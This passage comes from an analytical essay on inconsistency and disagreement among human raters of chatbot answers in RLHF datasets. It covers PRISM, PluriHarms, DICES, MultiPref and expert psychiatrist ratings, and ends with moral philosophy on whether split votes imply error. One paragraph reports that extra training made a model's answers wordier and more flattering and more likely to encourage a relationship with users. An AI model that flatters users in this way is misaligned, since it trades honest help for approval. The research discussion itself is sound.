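The 56% is the typical rater's rate of inconsistency in a much wider pool of 43,933 pairs, and the overall rate in that pool is close, at 54.9%. But a wider pool also includes more pairs of answers that really differ. Four answers to one opening prompt make six pairs, so PRISM's 8,011 conversations could supply up to about 48,000 pairs with the same prompt but different answers. If the pool consists mainly of such pairs, most of the "inconsistency" is raters correctly telling good answers from bad ones. The 20% is the better of the two figures,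 though it has its own problems.

### Similar prompts in different words

To study constructed preferences, Ghafouri and colleagues used *PluriHarms*, in which Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people in the United States score 150 prompts from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximum potential harm). No prompt appeared twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for prompts with similar meanings and found seven pairs. These gave 673 comparisons between two scores from the same person, and in 240 of them (36%) the scores were at least 15 points apart.

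Many of these gaps were reasonable. By the researchers' own assessment, only three of the seven pairs were equivalent. In the other four, one prompt was clearly worse, for instance because it asked for more graphic detail. Raters scored the worse prompt more than 15 points higher in 106 comparisons, which the appendix classifies as consistent, yet the same 106 gaps are among the 240 inconsistencies. (The main text defines "consistent" differently for these pairs, but only the appendix's definition fits the published averages.)

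How Li and colleagues built the benchmark may explain why such similar prompts differ in harm. For each of 5,692 starting prompts, they had a language model write 11 versions ranging from harmless to plainly harmful, and they kept at most two. Two prompts that look like rewordings may therefore be versions of the same starting prompt that were meant to differ in harm.

The three equivalent pairs are a better test. Overall, 16.7% of the comparisons on these pairs showed a gap of more than 30 points, but the pairs differed a lot:

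| Subject of the two prompts | Average scores | Gaps of more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Public facts about bank executives' education | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Looking for weaknesses in software | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Hazardous technical instructions | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

The pair about executives hardly tests sensitivity to wording, since almost everyone considered both prompts harmless. Without that pair, 23% of the gaps are large. On the hazardous pair, one rater scored one version 100 and the other version 0.

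With the hazardous prompts, the average score fell by 14.9 points from one version to the other. Either the wording pushed many raters in the same direction, or they noticed a difference in meaning that the researchers considered unimportant. The two versions in the software pair may also differ in meaning, since one promises not to exploit the weaknesses and the other asks for detailed steps. In another of the seven pairs, the researchers treated a stated wish to avoid harm as a real difference, and it isn't obvious why that promise should count for less.

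Even perfectly equivalent prompts wouldn't isolate the effect of wording, because some raters would presumably give the same software prompt different scores on two occasions. PluriHarms can't show how many would, but the kidney studies found that people sometimes contradict themselves on hard cases when nothing of substance has changed. The averages for the two software prompts were almost identical, so the large gaps must have gone in both directions. The wording may have affected different people in opposite ways, but ordinary noise would produce the same result. A better experiment would give some raters the same prompt twice and others the original and a reworded version, then compare the gaps.

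Ghafouri and colleagues also surveyed people using reworded prompts, but the survey had only 15 participants and two pairs of harm prompts. About 13% of participants, which would be two people, shifted by 15 points or more. That is hard to reconcile with the reported average shift of 17.7 points between the two versions of a prompt.

### What happens when the least consistent raters are dropped

Discarding inconsistent raters, as developers might want to do if those raters' labels contain little information, can change which prompts are judged harmful. PluriHarms reports that filtering them out flipped the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. Its simulation repeatedly drew five raters, counted scores above 50 as votes for "harmful", and compared the verdicts of all raters with those of the more consistent half and the less consistent half.

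The counts in the appendix suggest a smaller effect. Using only the more consistent half of the raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. Together these make 28 prompts, or 18.7%, which is close to the published figure, but that total doesn't measure the effect of dropping the least consistent raters.

A bigger problem is how the researchers measured consistency. PluriHarms has no repeated prompts, so they grouped different prompts by theme and calculated a ratio for each rater:

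inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within a theme / variance expected from the same number of their scores picked at random

A low ratio means that someone gives similar scores to prompts on the same theme. But the prompts in a theme can range from mild to appalling, and a careful rater should give them different scores. In a statistical model that took account of raters' characteristics, about half of the remaining variance in the ratio was between themes and only 11% was between raters, as one would expect if the ratio mostly reflects how varied the prompts in each theme are.

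Raters with low ratios also judged prompts more harshly. The half with lower ratios gave scores 13 points higher on average, and the correlation between a rater's ratio and average score was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters tend to be lenient, so treating all raters equally gives too much influence to unstable, permissive judgments. But strict raters may look consistent only because the scale stops at 100. Someone who considers one prompt terrible and another even worse may have to give both the maximum score.

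The ratio partly protects against this because it compares each rater's scores only with that rater's other scores. If someone scores every prompt between 95 and 100, their scores vary little within themes but also vary little overall, so their ratio can still be close to 1. The ratio doesn't protect against a rater who gives most prompts the maximum but scores a few harmless ones very low.

Suppose a strict rater gives a score of 100 to 80% of all prompts and 0 to the rest, while a lenient rater gives 100 to only the worst 20%. Both always apply a fixed standard, and their scores have the same variance over the whole set (1,600). Now suppose that every prompt in one theme meets the strict rater's standard for harm, but only half meet the lenient rater's. The strict rater gives every prompt in the theme 100, so their ratio is 0. The lenient rater gives 100 to half of them and 0 to the other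 half, so their variance is 2,500 and their ratio is about 1.6. By this measure the lenient rater looks worse than random, although both raters are equally consistent.

The themes came from a framework for classifying harm, so they may well contain few harmless prompts, and the real data could show the same effect. If so, a filter that seems to remove noise actually removes people with a higher bar for calling something harmful, which shifts the verdicts towards "harmful". To show that consistency itself matters, researchers would have to identify raters who contradict themselves when they rate the same item twice, then compare the effect of dropping them with the effect of dropping equally lenient but consistent raters. Ghafouri and colleagues say it remains an open question whether filtering would produce better reward models.

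### Carelessness, noise and averages

Inattention may explain some of the raters' inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues disagree, because their PluriHarms analysis excluded people who failed attention checks and the remaining raters sensibly told clear-cut prompts apart. Inattention should have affected those prompts as well as the reworded pairs. This is a fair point, but people who pass a few checks can still slip somewhere among 150 prompts, and a swing from 100 to 0 looks more like a slip than a subtle effect of wording. Five of the 100 raters scored the paired prompts about bank executives more than 30 points apart for no apparent reason, which gives a rough idea of how common slips are. If slips are equally common elsewhere, they account for about a fifth of the large gaps on the other two equivalent pairs. The share would be higher if raters pay less attention to difficult or technical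 prompts.

The researchers are sympathetic to the view that better statistical models could deal with noisy labels, as long as the models don't treat all errors as random. Averaging doesn't remove errors that raters share. On the hazardous pair, the average scores of 91 people were 14.9 points apart, and adding more raters of the same kind would probably leave a similar gap. A statistical model could correct for an effect of wording only if someone had measured that effect.

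The most practical objection is that RLHF works. If the labels were mostly meaningless, it is hard to see how training on them could produce chatbots that people like. Ghafouri and colleagues offer three possible explanations: the bad labels may do little harm in ordinary use, models may learn robust patterns despite them, or the evaluations may share the flaws of the training data. They don't claim to know which is right.

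*PRISM-X*, a follow-up to PRISM, provides some evidence that raters hold the preferences they report. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 of the original participants back after two years to talk to several models without knowing which was which. One was a standard version of Meta's Llama, and another was the same model further trained on everyone's PRISM scores. Participants preferred the model trained on the scores. Pure noise couldn't have produced this result, so the scores must have captured something that many participants still liked two years later.

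It is less clear that they captured anyone's values. The extra training also made the model's answers wordier, more flattering and more likely to encourage a relationship with the user. The participants may have been rewarding the same qualities that attracted them two years earlier, which would fit the explanation that training data and evaluations share the same flaws.

The experiment also tested a version that adapted to each participant's past scores, but it was only marginally better than the version trained on everyone's scores. Perhaps people's tastes in chatbots are mostly shared, or perhaps the personal part of each score is mostly noise, as Ghafouri and colleagues would expect. The adaptation method may also have been too weak to pick up individual tastes from so few scores.

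### What it would cost to check

Developers could settle much of this by deliberately repeating items. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that 5–8% of each rater's items be repeats, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, five people give a total of 10,000 ratings at $0.50 each, and 500 repeats add $250 to the $5,000 budget. For more important datasets, they suggest also rewording 10–15% of the items without changing their meaning. "Is this response helpful?" can become "Does this response assist the user effectively?", but changing "accurate" to "accurate and complete" adds a new requirement. They also recommend an "unsure" option for raters without a preference.

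Repeating 5% of items works less well when each person rates only a few. The researchers want 15 to 20 repeats per person to judge whether an individual is reliable. PRISM participants gave about 46 scores each on average, so 5% would be only about two repeats per person. Across the whole dataset, it would be about 3,400 repeats, none of them selected for being inconsistent. That would be enough to compare how consistently people rate greetings and political questions, but not to identify which raters to trust.

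## How much do raters disagree on contested questions, and why?

Raters disagree a lot about chatbot answers, even when they only have to decide which one is more useful. They seem to disagree somewhat more about safety and values, but the gap is smaller than you might expect. In both cases, some of the disagreement probably arises because the same rater doesn't always judge the same answers the same way.

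### Ordinary quality and contested values

Early RLHF datasets provide little information about disagreement because usually only one person rated each prompt. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that Anthropic's 2022 data on helpful and harmless answers contains 169,352 comparisons by 115 people, with only one person rating each comparison. The 72–77% raw agreement among 40 contractors, mentioned earlier, dates from the same period.

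More recent datasets contain several judgments of each item. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) analyses two of them, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which mostly cover ordinary requests to chatbots. For *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 computer science students judge 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's data, once by scoring each answer separately and once by choosing between the two.

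In DICES, a 2023 dataset of value-laden judgments, many people rated the safety of the same chatbot conversations. The agreement figure for DICES comes from *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025). In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated chatbot answers to invented messages from fictional people with mental-health problems.

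These researchers used three measures of agreement. Weighted kappa penalises large differences between raters more heavily than small ones. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters and compares their disagreement with what chance would produce. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the answers rather than from differences between raters or from error. All three can be read on the same scale as ordinary kappa.

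| Task | Raters | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better of two answers (MultiPref) | 4 per pair | Weighted kappa | 0.27 |
| Scoring the helpfulness of two answers (HelpSteer2) | 3–5 per pair | Weighted kappa | 0.39 |
| Choosing the better of two answers, and by how much (Dsouza and Kovatchev) | 2 per pair | Weighted kappa | 0.43 |
| Scoring the quality of one answer (Dsouza and Kovatchev) | 2 per answer | Weighted kappa | 0.48 |
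| Rating the safety of a conversation (DICES) | 123 per item | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.24 |
| Rating mental-health answers on eight factors (Jafari and colleagues) | 3 per answer | ICC | 0.27 |

Agreement on the value-laden tasks is at the low end of the range, but agreement on MultiPref is no higher. The comparison is rough because the measures differ and all of them fall when the items are similar to one another. Half of the students' pairs also came from the harmlessness part of Anthropic's data, so their figures don't measure agreement on ordinary quality alone.

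The PRISM survey gives a cleaner contrast because the same people answered both kinds of question. Before participants chatted with any models, Kirk and colleagues asked them to rate the importance of various qualities from 0 to 100. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness averaged 86–89, with standard deviations of 14–16. Reflecting the user's own values averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26. Most participants therefore wanted accurate and well-written answers, but they were divided over how important it is for a chatbot to reflect their values.

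Some of this disagreement may be inconsistency, since raters with identical views can still give different answers. If two such raters each departed from their shared view 14% of the time, as people did on the least stable kidney case, their kappa would be about 0.52, provided both options were equally common. The students' agreement isn't far below that. For kappa to fall to 0.27, as in MultiPref, each rater would have to depart from the shared view 24% of the time, so inconsistency probably isn't the whole explanation there.

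### Prompts, people and groups

Harm scores can vary because some prompts are more harmful than others, because individuals or groups judge differently, or by chance. Li and colleagues came closest to separating these causes in PluriHarms, since all 100 of their raters scored the same 150 prompts.

The researchers recorded which harmful actions, effects and values each prompt involved, and these features explained about 27% of the variation in harm scores. The raters' characteristics, including age, gender, education, politics, empathy and moral values, explained only 2.3%. That share rose to 6.9% when the statistical model also allowed for combinations of characteristics, such as education together with political views. On average, people with more experience of online abuse gave higher harm scores, while more educated, male and liberal raters gave lower ones. Race, income, sexual orientation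 and the importance of religion didn't predict scores on their own.

People can still differ in ways that no questionnaire captures. Li and colleagues also had language models predict individual scores. GPT-4.1's predictions were off by 25.4 points on the 100-point scale when it was given the average scores for 100 other prompts, and by 19.6 points when it was given the particular person's scores for those prompts. Using the person's own scores therefore reduced the error by 23%, although some of that gain may come from learning how strict they are or which part of the scale they use. The remaining error is a mixture of noise and opinions that the model did not learn, and the two are hard to separate because no prompt appeared twice.

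These percentages also depend on which prompts the researchers chose. They aimed for 64% of the prompts to be near the middle of their harm scale, to get borderline cases. Raters disagreed most about prompts with middling to fairly high levels of harm, such as a question about which objects the academic literature on self-harm mentions most often. If the set had contained only clearly harmless and clearly harmful prompts, such as questions about the weather and requests for help with trafficking, the prompt would have explained nearly all the variation in the ratings.

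In DICES, an alpha of 0.24 means very roughly that a quarter of the variation in ratings depends on the conversation, and the rest comes from the raters and from noise. Xu and colleagues found that raters' demographics predicted these ratings only weakly. Demographics were more informative about ratings of toxicity, offensiveness and politeness. Politeness ratings differed strongly by race but also had the highest agreement of the datasets they compared (an alpha of 0.44), so groups can differ clearly even where people agree fairly well.

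Jafari and colleagues, however, cite DICES as evidence that demographics systematically predict disagreement about safety. Both descriptions could be right, because with 123 ratings per item, researchers can detect average differences between groups that are much too small to predict what any one member will think.

PRISM can't provide a similar breakdown because its participants wrote their own prompts. Each prompt had only one rater, so an unusual score could be due to the prompt or the rater. Some participants happened to ask the same question, such as the seven religious and seven non-religious participants who asked whether God exists. Kirk and colleagues report that people's preferences differed even when the question was the same. But each participant saw answers from up to four of the 21 models, so these people weren't all comparing the same answers.

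Regional differences in PRISM are also hard to interpret, because people from different regions asked about different things and model rankings were unstable even in random samples of 100 people. A Llama model ranked seven places lower among participants from Asia than overall, and a Mistral model ranked seven places higher among those from Africa.

In PRISM, no model would be the top choice of US participants more than 45% of the time when shown beside three others. Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model is likely to satisfy everyone. That may well be true, but the 45% figure doesn't measure disagreement between people. The same person can prefer one model's answer about abortion and another's soup recipe, so even people with identical preferences might have no majority favourite.

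### How the available answers affect disagreement

For the Community Alignment project at Meta, Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with a speech, and chose among four answers to each. For most prompts, two of the answers leaned towards opposite values, either traditional versus secular values or economic and physical security versus self-expression. A third was balanced, and the fourth was the ordinary output of a Llama model.

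People varied widely within each country, but the five countries looked similar. This is surprising because the two contrasts come from research on the World Values Survey, where they account for large differences between countries. But that survey asks about topics such as God, abortion and national pride, so country may matter a good deal for those questions and very little for travel tips.

Some of the measured variation within countries may come from random choices. The main analysis left out every choice of the ordinary Llama answer, which made up 61% of choices in the United States and 35% in India. That would leave the average American with only about three choices on each contrast. Someone who picked at random among the other three answers would get an exactly balanced score only about a quarter of the time, so they would usually appear to lean one way. Random choices would also produce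 scores that cluster around the middle, as the real ones did. People surely differ in their values, but checking whether each person leans the same way on different prompts would show how much of the variation reflects those differences.

The project also found that raters may agree only because the answers they compare reflect similar values. Suppose a user writes that they are struggling with a loss. A religious rater might want an answer that draws on faith, while a secular rater might not. If all the answers are secular, the two raters may choose the same one, and the dataset will record agreement. When the researchers sampled four answers from a model in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets included one with traditional values. When they asked a model for four answers that represented diverse values, the figure rose to 60%.

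They used this method to build the Community Alignment dataset, with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people. For each of 2,582 prompts, at least ten people compared responses, so researchers can separate differences between prompts from differences between people.

### Do experts agree more?

If disagreement came mainly from ignorance or carelessness, experts should agree much more than the public. Jafari and colleagues tested this with three certified psychiatrists, who rated 360 answers from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. After practising and discussing the scales together for 90 minutes, each psychiatrist scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including empathy, correctness and potential harm.

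Agreement was poor on all eight criteria. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) ranged from 0.295 for active listening to 0.087 for boundaries, which covers how clearly the answer explains the limits of an AI's role and when to seek professional help.

In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described different clinical philosophies. Expert A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone and was fairly satisfied if it couldn't. Expert B cared most about empathy and practical next steps, because a person who gets a cold answer may close the chat and never try again. Expert C emphasised culture and stage of life and was the strictest overall.

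The raters disagreed most on boundaries, where C gave 92% of the answers a 2. Of the 170 answers that A scored 4, C gave 163 a 2. C wanted the chatbot to remind users explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't pretend to be therapy.

Jafari and colleagues argue that more discussion wouldn't resolve the disagreement, since one expert would have to give up a defensible philosophy. As one of the psychiatrists put it, "There's no blood test for a good response." But the wording of the scale may also have contributed. To earn a 4 on boundaries, an answer had to state its role clearly and recommend professional care where warranted. C seems to have applied that wording more literally than A did. If raters had scored separately whether the answer identified itself as an AI and whether it suggested professional help, A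 and C might have agreed on both points, though probably not on how much a missing disclaimer matters.

The low ICCs also make the disagreement sound larger than it was. Scores were typically about half a point from the panel's average on a five-point scale. Most answers scored well, which left few real differences for the psychiatrists to agree on, much as the two veterinary examiners had a low kappa because nearly all the dogs passed. This type of ICC also counts differences in raters' overall strictness as disagreement. A's scores averaged 4.19 and C's 3.64, but a strict and a lenient rater can still prefer the same answer in every pair. RLHF usually relies on such comparisons, so there might be less disagreement in its data than these scores suggest.

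Expert C's scores also may not fit the claim that each expert applied a coherent philosophy. C gave the highest scores on the two harm scales, averaging 4.73 and 4.78, and Jafari and colleagues interpret this as C seeing more potential harm. But on their written scale, 5 means no foreseeable harm. If C followed it, C saw less harm in the answers than the other two experts did, which doesn't fit the description of C as strict across the board.

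They also report that disagreement was highest on suicide and self-harm, but in their own figures it was slightly higher for answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations (an average deviation of 0.602 points, against 0.598 for answers about suicide). The experts disagreed least about answers on ADHD, where the average deviation was 0.461, only about 0.14 points lower than for suicide.

Even so, the study suggests that expertise won't remove disagreement. Experts can recognize that telling someone with psychosis to stop their medication is dangerous, but their training doesn't settle how to weigh a prominent disclaimer against the risk of putting off someone who needs help. Psychiatrists also disagree about diagnoses, which seem more factual. In field trials of their main diagnostic manual, agreement between clinicians assessing the same patient ranged from a kappa of 0.20 to 0.78, depending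 on the diagnosis.

Hiring more experts wouldn't settle the dispute. By the standard formula, the average rating from about eight similar psychiatrists would reach an ICC of 0.75, which Jafari and colleagues count as excellent, but it would still be a compromise between philosophies. The researchers recommend asking experts to state their philosophy before they rate anything, so that developers can keep the different standards separate. Because the study had only one expert per philosophy, it can't distinguish the effect of a philosophy from one person's habits. A larger study that recorded each expert's philosophy could show whether psychiatrists who share one agree with each other.

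### Four causes of disagreement

Oesterling and colleagues distinguish between disagreements caused by errors, unclear instructions and differences in values. Raters can also disagree because the item itself is ambiguous. The prompts and answers below come from the datasets, but the raters' reasons are hypothetical.

| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| Carelessness | An answer recommends the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers, for a different problem in number theory. One rater doesn't check it. |
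| Ambiguous item | A user tells the chatbot to pretend to be a database server. One answer introduces itself as a server, and the other shows a command prompt and waits. |
| Different readings of the criterion | A user insists on stealing a car. Asked about "quality", one rater rewards the answer that suggests Uber because it is useful, and another rewards the firmer appeal to the law. |
| Different values | A user asks about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One rater prefers the answer that rejects the idea, and another prefers the answer that lists some. |

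Even these examples are not clear-cut. The rater who accepted the sieve may have lacked the mathematics to spot the mistake, however careful they were. In their dispute about boundaries, the psychiatrists differed both in how they read a criterion and in their values. Some of their other disagreements may have come from ambiguous items, because the raters knew almost nothing about the user. Expert B pointed out that two raters may imagine different people receiving the same answer.

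The *Diverging Preferences* researchers tried to identify causes in real data. They looked at pairs on which raters had preferred different answers, leaving out those where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. Such pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. After developing ten categories from 100 of these pairs in each dataset, three of the researchers classified 50 more from each. A pair could have several causes:

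| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear task | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |

Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than mistakes. If so, most of those preferences are about style, and moral questions come up mainly in disagreements about refusals. High disagreement in an ordinary preference dataset is therefore weak evidence that its raters hold different values.

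This method can't establish the causes of disagreement, though, because the researchers inferred them from the text without asking the raters. Almost any two answers differ in length, so length is nearly always available as an explanation. To show that length causes disagreement, the researchers would also need to know how often the answers differ in length when raters agree. The researchers agreed only moderately with each other on the causes, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58.

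Mistakes could also account for many of the divided pairs. If four raters shared an opinion but each chose against it at random 10% of the time, about 34% of pairs would have at least one dissenter. That is close to the 39% in MultiPref, although the low kappa there suggests that occasional mistakes don't fully explain the disagreement.

Asking raters for their reasons is a more direct way to learn why they disagree. In the Community Alignment dataset, raters explained 44% of their choices. One said they preferred an answer because it gave measured advice and recognised that children develop at their own pace. Such explanations could reveal that two raters understood a prompt differently. But raters may invent a respectable reason after choosing, and few would admit that they hadn't read the answers.

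In an experiment, Dsouza and Kovatchev had the same students judge the same items in both formats, deliberately leaving "quality" undefined to allow for personal interpretations. The items with the largest disagreements in one format were mostly different from those in the other, with an overlap of only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. If certain items were inherently ambiguous, students should have disagreed about them in both formats, so the researchers conclude that disagreement depends more on the design of the task than on the item. But with two raters per item, chance has a large influence on which items show a big gap. The overlap might have been just as low if the students had repeated the task in the same format, which the study didn't test.

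In the same experiment, when the students could prefer either answer or neither, two of them gave the same verdict 59% of the time (kappa 0.40). Each student's choices matched the preferences implied by their own separate scores 60% of the time (kappa 0.50). The students therefore agreed with themselves across formats only slightly more than they agreed with each other within a single format. If firm personal values had caused most of their disagreements, each student should have been much closer to their own earlier judgments than to a classmate's. However, the change of format may itself have lowered self-agreement.

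## When raters disagree about a moral question, is one of them wrong?

A rater who disagrees with the others has made a mistake only if the question has a right answer, and that depends partly on why the developer asked it. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three jobs raters might be doing: copying the designers' judgment, supplying evidence, or deciding how the system should behave. Developers rarely say which job they intend, and a label that is an error in one may be a good label in another.

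### Three jobs for a rater

In Coyne's extension model, raters judge the cases that the designers have no time to judge. They should answer as the designers would, and the designers can freely overrule them. OpenAI's InstructGPT project of 2022 worked largely like this. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and when choosing raters they used 75% agreement with their own labels as a soft cut-off.

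In the evidence model, a rater's judgment gives the designers a reason to change their minds. It may be evidence about a fact, such as whether a chatbot recommended the right dose of medicine, or about what a community thinks, such as whether people find a song lyric offensive. Coyne places Anthropic's 2022 work in this model because its researchers let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter raters by agreement. It is hard to tell from those choices whether the raters were meant to detect harm or report opinions about it.

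In the authority model, raters' judgments count because of who the raters are, whether or not they are likely to be right. Coyne compares the raters to a "mini-legislature". One crowdworker lacks this authority, but a random or representative group might have it if the developer agrees to be bound by the group's decisions. Coyne's example is "jury learning", a 2022 method that predicts how each rater would judge a comment and lets the developer choose which groups' votes count, and in what proportions. The developer still picks the jury, so the raters' authority is limited.

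| What the raters are for | What counts as an error | Whom to recruit | What to do with a split vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | An answer the designers would reject | People who judge as the designers do | Treat it as noise, or overrule it |
| Evidence about a fact | A false answer | People with relevant knowledge or experience | Find the likelier answer, usually by majority |
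| Evidence about a community's views | Misreporting your own view, or misjudging other people's | A representative sample | Record the proportions |
| Authority to decide | Only an unreasonable reading of the question | A random, representative group | Apply a fair rule, by default the majority |

"Reliable" means something different in each row. Agreement between raters is a sensible check when they are all aiming at the same target, but Coyne thinks it is inappropriate when they are reporting a community's views or exercising authority. A kappa of 0.3 would be alarming for labels on medicine doses, but in an opinion poll it may just mean that opinions differ.

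Self-consistency matters in every row, since a random answer is neither good evidence nor a meaningful vote. But how to handle an erratic rater depends on what the ratings are for. A developer looking for facts can drop the rater, while dropping someone from a representative panel is closer to taking away their vote.

A developer can't select raters for agreeing with the company and then claim that they speak for the public. Coyne warns that a company could use this to launder responsibility, appearing to share the blame for harmful answers with raters it controlled. Raters can more easily provide both evidence about the right answer and the authority to settle it, as a court jury does. People have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to be right and because the jurors were chosen at random.

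### When a majority is probably right

Suppose that a moral question does have a right answer and that raters supply evidence about it. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed how a majority can then do better than its members. If every voter has the same chance of being right, that chance is above 50%, and their errors are independent, the majority becomes more accurate as the group grows and approaches certainty. For five raters who are each right with probability p, the chance that at least three are right is:

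P(majority right) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If p is 0.6, this comes to 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078, or about 68%. But if p is 0.4, the majority is right only 32% of the time, and adding raters makes it worse:

| Number of raters | Majority right if each is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
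| 101 | 98% | 2% |

A developer can't tell from the labels alone which column applies. A large panel will split about 60/40 whether its members are right 60% of the time or 40% of the time, but the majority is right in the first case and wrong in the second. The developer could distinguish the two cases by testing raters on questions with known answers, which is possible for medicine doses. Nobody has an answer key for contested moral questions, and a developer who uses the company's own answers as the key is using the extension model again.

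Independence is an even bigger problem. Raters who never meet can still make the same mistakes because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, they share evidence, concepts and circumstances. The bias towards long answers mentioned earlier would have this effect. Suppose each rater is right 70% of the time on three quarters of prompts, but only 30% of the time on the remaining quarter, where the worse answer is longer. Each rater is still right 60% of the time overall, and a majority of five is right about 67% of the time, almost as often as if their errors were independent. But a majority of 101 raters is right only 75% of the time, rather than 98%. Adding more raters won't improve on that, because it makes the majority more likely to choose the longer answer on the prompts where that answer is worse.

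Analysing the two groups of prompts separately would restore independence, since the errors within each group are unrelated. But the raters are usually wrong on the second group, so they would no longer count as competent there. The encyclopedia describes this as a general dilemma: holding more shared influences fixed makes independence more plausible, but makes it less plausible that voters are competent in every remaining situation. It helps more to recruit people with different blind spots than to add more who share the same ones.

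The theorem also applies only if a right answer exists before anyone votes. That answer could come from a standard a society has already settled on, so it need not be a moral truth independent of all human opinion. But the raters must be answering a definite question, which a vague instruction such as "pick the less harmful answer" doesn't give them.

### Three readings of a 60/40 split

Suppose 100 raters consider whether the chatbot should tell the manager who wants to avoid hiring women that doing so is wrong. Sixty say yes and 40 say no. If they all understood the question and know the relevant facts, then carelessness, ambiguity and ignorance don't explain the split.

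A moral realist believes that there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks. If there is a truth about this case, one camp is wrong. Kölbel (2004) gives the argument in *Faultless Disagreement*. If the chatbot ought to object, the 40 believe something false, and if it isn't true that it ought to, the 60 do.

In *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, Enoch (2008) examines arguments that treat disagreement as evidence against objective moral truth and finds most of them weak. Many ancient Greeks accepted slavery and people today reject it, but this shows only that no view of slavery has been universal. The Greeks may have been mistaken. Enoch attributes moral error to hard questions, poor reasoning, lack of sympathy and, above all, self-interest. For example, the philosophers Peter Singer and Peter Unger argue that people should give almost all their money to famine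 relief. Even if they are right, it is not surprising that hardly anyone agrees, because agreeing means either giving up the money or thinking very badly of oneself.

That explanation helps realism but makes majorities look less trustworthy, because shared self-interest can lead many people to the same mistake. For example, if most raters dislike being lectured by a chatbot, they have a common reason to favour the neutral answer, whatever its merits. A realist can be sure that someone is wrong about the manager but have little reason to think it is the 40.

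Realism has more trouble with disagreements that would persist even if everyone were fully informed and reasoned well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) discusses a possible example from research on the American South, where a "culture of honor" permits harsher responses to insults than people accept in the North. Some philosophers think this difference would persist under those conditions, though they admit the evidence is tentative. Kölbel asks how someone who has all the evidence and makes no error in reasoning could still have a false belief.

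Realists can answer that a rater can be wrong without being at fault. Hu (2020), in *The epistemic account of faultless disagreement*, defends the view that two people can both follow the proper norms for forming beliefs even though one of them believes something false. If that is right, some raters are wrong in a way that no attention check or extra training would detect. Raters can also be wrong when a question has no determinate answer. Enoch points out that if it is indeterminate whether abortion is permissible, then people who think it definitely permissible and people who think it definitely impermissible are both mistaken.

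A relativist can say that neither side is wrong. Harman argues in *What is Moral Relativism?* (1978) that a moral demand applies to someone only if they accept it, or would accept it but for ignorance, bad reasoning or some other non-moral defect. He thinks people can rationally accept different demands without sharing any deeper principle. His example comes from Richard Brandt's study of the Hopi, who seemed not to accept as strong a demand against hurting animals as middle-class Americans did, and not because they were ignorant or confused. When raters split 60/40, both groups could likewise be right, each by their own morality. But Harman's account requires that neither judgment rest on a factual mistake or faulty reasoning, and it excludes borderline cases, so a split vote alone is poor evidence that raters have different moralities.

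The usual objection to relativism is that it treats real disputes as misunderstandings. If one person says George is tall for a man and another says he is short for a basketball player, they aren't disagreeing. Likewise, if "wrong" means "wrong by my standards", the two camps aren't disagreeing, although they think they are. Harman gives what he calls only a partial answer, which is that people normally make moral judgments on the assumption that their listeners share their standards. If they do share them, the dispute is real, and if not, they are judging by different standards without realising it.

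In Kölbel's version of relativism, the two camps still disagree, because one affirms the claim that the other denies. But the claim's truth depends on a person's perspective, so each camp can be right from its own. This is plausible for Kölbel's main examples, which concern taste, such as whether Matisse was a better artist than Picasso. It is less plausible that people think the wrongness of sex discrimination depends on perspective in this way. Harman's version is also awkward here, because he considers it a misuse of language to judge someone by a morality they don't accept. If the manager rejects equal treatment even in their most basic values, then on his view it would be improper to tell them that their plan is wrong of them.

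Someone who treats moral disagreement as a matter of fair procedure asks who should decide. Waldron (2006), in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, argues that elected legislatures rather than courts should settle disputes about rights, because people who must live with a decision have a claim to an equal say in it. Someone shut out can fairly ask, "How dare they exclude my say?" Eisgruber (2002), in *Democracy and Disagreement*, quotes a passage in which Waldron describes majority decision as a way of giving each person's view equal weight. On this reading, the majority in a 60–40 split wins because it is larger, and the minority isn't necessarily wrong.

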